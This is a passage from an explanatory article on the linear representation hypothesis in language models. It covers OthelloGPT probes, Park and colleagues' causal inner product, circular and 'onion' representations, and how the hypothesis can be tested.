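| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0% | 33.9% | 34.8% | 34.4% |

Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy. An accuracy of 90.9% is too high for a vector that contains only the latest move, so the rows may not all start at the same place in the network. Comparing the later layers is therefore safer.

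The colour of a disc depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then t × m is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. This is the exclusive-or pattern, so a network can store t and m along two directions without making the colour linearly readable. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%, close to the 75% score, because an average of about 54% of the squares are occupied over a full game.

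To test whether the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues altered the board in 1,000 unfinished games. They turned an opponent's disc into the current player's by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 when the activations were unchanged. The earlier paper's method, which adjusts activations step by step with a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors. For removing a disc, the linear method reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

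A linear probe's failure on one description of a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network stores the concept nonlinearly. The rules are the same for both players, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for finding legal moves than "black" and "white", even though the colors are the obvious categories for a spectator. In a harder, hypothetical example from Nanda and colleagues, a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

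If researchers may redefine a concept after each failed test, no evidence can count against the hypothesis. The redefinition in Othello is convincing because it led to other predictions that proved correct. The new directions controlled the network's moves, and some of its attention heads (the parts that bring in information from earlier in the sequence) attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

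Late in the game, the network often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably also has simpler ways of finding them than working out the whole board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, so the finding that such models learn the board does not depend on one network.

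### One inner product for three claims

The three claims about directions concern parallel differences, linear probes and the effects of moving an activation. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved that they are closely connected at a language model's output. The model turns a text x into a final vector λ(x), gives each possible next word y a vector γ(y), and sets

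P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

This has the same form as the skip-gram formula, with the text in place of the middle word. It follows that

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the differences between output vectors for all male–female pairs are positive multiples of one vector, the same weighted sum of λ(x) determines the log odds for every pair, up to a positive scale factor. This weighted sum is a linear probe on the text's representation, λ(x).

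Changing the output instead requires a direction for λ that makes female words more likely without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. This direction has a positive inner product with the gender difference and a zero inner product with the difference for every concept causally separable from gender.

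This direction usually differs from the gender difference. Suppose the output vectors are the stretched ones from the four-word example: (2, 2) for man, (5, 10) for woman, (6, −4) for king and (9, 4) for queen. The gender difference is (3, 8) and the royalty difference is (4, −6). Adding (3, 8) to λ raises the log odds of woman over man by 73, but it also lowers the log odds of king over man by 36. Adding (0.6, 0.4), the classifier's weights from the earlier example, raises the log odds of woman over man by 5 and leaves those of king over man unchanged.

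The two directions coincide under an inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal, which Park and colleagues call a causal inner product. They estimate it with the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. In the example, ⟨u, v⟩ is 0.16u₁v₁ + 0.04u₂v₂. The inner product of (3, 8) and (4, −6) is then 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, and Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns (3, 8) into (0.48, 0.32), which is parallel to (0.6, 0.4).

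The formula assumes that causally separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so knowing that a random word is French would not help predict its gender. Even with this assumption, many inner products would meet the condition. Park and colleagues chose the simplest and say they have no principled reason to prefer it.

#### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

In "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models", Park et al. tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, most of them from the Bigger Analogy Test Set. The number of word pairs per concept ranged from 4 for possessives (he–his) to 63 for plurals, with 11 for gender. For each pair, they averaged the vector differences of the other pairs in the same concept and measured how far the pair's own difference extended along that average. For 26 concepts, the differences aligned with the average much better than those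 of random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus–seats.

Unlike an analogy score, this measure does not depend on which other words are nearby.

The directions also worked for probing and intervention. The French–Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction did not. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the gender vector to the context embedding λ changed the most likely word to "queen", and a larger multiple removed "king" from the top five. Adding the gender vector also made "woman" the most likely next word after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

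These interventions are a weaker test than those in Othello because no layers follow λ. Adding a vector to λ therefore changes the log odds between any two words by the inner product of that vector with the difference between the words' output vectors. The experiment confirms that the output vectors have the required geometry, but it cannot show that earlier layers use this direction to compute with gender.

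#### Random vectors are nearly orthogonal too

Under the estimated inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that the geometry respects meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha and colleagues, objects that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Using the estimated inner product is also equivalent to whitening the output vectors, a linear map that gives them equal variance in every direction, and then taking the ordinary inner product. Whitening removes correlations whatever their source. In an expanded version of their argument, Golechha and colleagues show that the output vectors of an untrained model have the same geometry after whitening.

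The directions that were not orthogonal formed groups, such as verb forms and pairs of languages. Shared words could explain part of this pattern. For example, the differences accept–accepts and accept–accepted both use "accept", so their cosine would be 0.5 even if the three words had random orthogonal vectors of equal length.

This is a strong objection to treating orthogonality as evidence of meaning, but it does not affect the finding that differences between paired words align with their average. Random vectors would not show this alignment, because differences between unrelated words do not share a direction.

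The dispute extends to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give each such concept its own vector and test more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Their theory predicts that the difference between the mammal and animal vectors is orthogonal to the animal vector. Lee and colleagues find the comparison with random vectors uninformative because replacing animal with a random vector r makes the inner product of mammal − r with r close to −‖r‖², which is necessarily far from zero.

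#### The last layer

Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers. Their proofs rely on the output formula, which applies only to the final vector. In most experiments, however, the clearest linear structure appears in earlier layers, and nobody has a good explanation for this. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probes and interventions for sentiment and political perspective worked best in the middle layers. In one study of traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy, the best layer was the 15th of 28.

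Part of the connection between the claims holds at any layer. Lee and colleagues note that adding αv to an activation raises its inner product with v by α‖v‖². A probe along v will therefore register the change, but the network's output may not change.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and do the same for the months of the year. Lee and colleagues list these circular representations among the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. We can describe the circle for the week by putting Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 360/7, or about 51, degrees further round.

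| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

A circle suits a repeating sequence such as the days of the week. Moving three days forward is a turn of 154 degrees from any starting day, so going from Friday to Monday needs no special rule for the end of the week. But moving one day forward does not add the same vector each time. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78) and the step from Friday to Saturday is (0.68, −0.54). These point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90.

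An interchange intervention shows why the network needs the whole plane. Suppose the base input contains Monday and the source contains Thursday. Swapping both coordinates gives Thursday, but swapping only the first gives (−0.90, 0), a point halfway between Thursday and Friday and not on the circle. Yao and colleagues describe the days and months as a two-dimensional structure that mediates the computation and for which no single direction suffices.

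Each day does have its own direction. The component along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the rest, so a linear classifier can tell Monday from all the other days. Seven features in superposition could form the same circle, much as features form a pentagon in the toy model. The best reason to treat the circle as one feature is that the days appear on it in calendar order, and nothing in the toy model would make seven mutually exclusive features take that order.

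The circle contradicts the claim that every feature is a single direction, but Yao and colleagues consider it compatible with linearity, because a feature can occupy a flat subspace of two or more dimensions. One could keep the one-dimensional claim by calling the two coordinates separate features, but Elhage and colleagues require features to be understandable independently of each other, and these would not be.

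The version of the hypothesis that allows subspaces still holds, but it is much weaker, because a plane can contain a circle, an exclusive-or pattern or any other arrangement of points. Describing how a network represents the days of the week therefore requires specifying both the plane and the shape within it.

### Order stored as size

The recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues (2024) are a different counterexample. They store several items at different orders of magnitude, which Lee and colleagues call an onion representation because the positions form layers of different sizes around a centre.

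In a one-dimensional version, a sequence has two tokens, each either A or B. The network represents A as 1 and B as −1, and adds the first token's value to one tenth of the second's.

| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 |
| B, A | −0.9 |
| B, B | −1.1 |

The sign of the value gives the first token. To find the second, a decoder subtracts the first token's contribution, 1 or −1, and takes the sign of the remainder. No linear classifier can identify the second token from the original value, because that token is A at 1.1 and −0.9 but B at 0.9 and −1.1. The best threshold classifies three of the four values correctly.

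Adding 0.2 changes the second token from B to A, whatever the first token is, and adding 2 changes the first token from B to A. Both steps point in the same direction, and their size determines which token changes. Replacing everything along this direction would therefore change both tokens, so a successful intervention has to work at the right scale.

In this example, the differences are parallel but the second token is not linearly readable. Garg and colleagues would count this as linear representation without linear accessibility, since their formula allows two features to have parallel vectors of different lengths. It is a counterexample to the usual claim that each feature has its own direction. The networks were gated recurrent units, which update one vector token by token, rather than transformers.

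### Relations between frequent terms

Merullo and colleagues (2025) asked when linear representations arise, using facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. Lee and colleagues describe their test. It takes the activation h_s of the subject at an intermediate layer and tries to predict the activation h_o of the object at the last layer with

h_o = Wh_s + b,

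where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject in the relation. If W left every vector unchanged, b would be the fixed offset of the word analogies. With a general W, the formula can also rotate and stretch the subject's vector, so a good fit does not show that the relation has a single direction.

Earlier work had found that this formula captures some relations, such as country and capital, but not others, such as company and chief executive, although the models had learned both well. Merullo and colleagues found an explanation in the training data of GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The linear relation tends to appear only when the subjects and objects often occur together in that data.

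This agrees with the contrast Ethayarajh and colleagues found in word embeddings between capitals, which often occur near their countries, and currencies, which rarely do. But it seems to conflict with Korchinski and colleagues' finding that deleting the direct pairings from the co-occurrence counts hardly affects analogies. Frequent co-occurrence might therefore indicate that a model has seen both terms in many informative contexts, rather than cause the linear relation. Lee and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the link is causal. An experiment that removed the joint occurrences from a language model's training text, but kept the other occurrences of each term, could help settle the question.

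### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

Smith (2024) pointed out that the usual statement of the hypothesis could mean either that all features are linear (the strong version) or that some are (the weak version). The circle and the onion count against the strong version. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it allows some features to be nonlinear. One good example confirms it, but doesn't show whether other features, or features in other models, are linear.

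The strong version is also harder to refute than it looks, because "feature" has no agreed definition. If a test fails, someone could say that the network uses a different feature, as the Othello network did.

In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues define a formal test of linearity for a stated model, layer, feature and set of data. A feature is linearly represented if, for some W and b, Wh + b predicts it from the activation h with an average error within a stated tolerance. The separate claim that the network uses the representation requires evidence that an intervention changes the output as predicted.

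When tested on the same layer 4 activations of OthelloGPT, with random legal games and a tolerance of 2%, "mine, yours or empty" passes with an error of 1%, while "black, white or empty" fails with an error of 25%. Neither result shows whether the hypothesis is true in general.

Under the proposal, the days of the week can count as linearly represented even when they lie on a circle, although the survey lists them as a counterexample. If the feature is which of the seven days an input mentions, a linear classifier can compute the component along each day's direction and choose the largest. On an exact circle, it makes no errors. If the feature is instead the number of the day from 0 to 6, with squared error, no linear formula fits all seven points. The proposal makes the claims testable, but it tests whether a concept is readable and does not describe the shape in which the network stores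 it.

#### Which representations count as the same

Yao and colleagues, writing in the same month, argue that a claim must also state which changes to a representation count as mere changes of description. They compare three sets of changes. If all invertible linear maps and shifts are allowed, the dimension of a subspace is meaningful but angles and lengths are not. If only rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling are allowed, angles are meaningful too. If only rotations and shifts are allowed, lengths are also meaningful.

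The choice is not entirely free, because some changes to a network's weights leave its output unchanged. An attention head compares positions by taking inner products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Doubling one coordinate of every query and halving the same coordinate of every key preserves these inner products, as it did for the two sets of vectors in skip-gram. This rescaling can change the cosine between two keys without changing the function the network computes, so the cosine is not a property of that function.

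Yao and colleagues accept that the angles found in one set of trained weights are facts about that network, but say that anyone who draws a more general conclusion must show that the angles are stable across training runs.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related 2024 theorem about whole models. Under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Whether differences at the output are parallel can thus be determined by the probabilities a model computes, while the angle between two differences depends on the choice of inner product.

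The findings in this section also differ in whether they survive an invertible linear map of the activations. Applying such a map to OthelloGPT's activations leaves the probe's 99% accuracy unchanged, as long as the probe's weights change to match. The map may turn the circle of days into an ellipse, but the days will still need two dimensions. It can also make Park and colleagues' nearly orthogonal concepts far from orthogonal, so their near-orthogonality can support a claim about meaning only with a reason for choosing their inner product.
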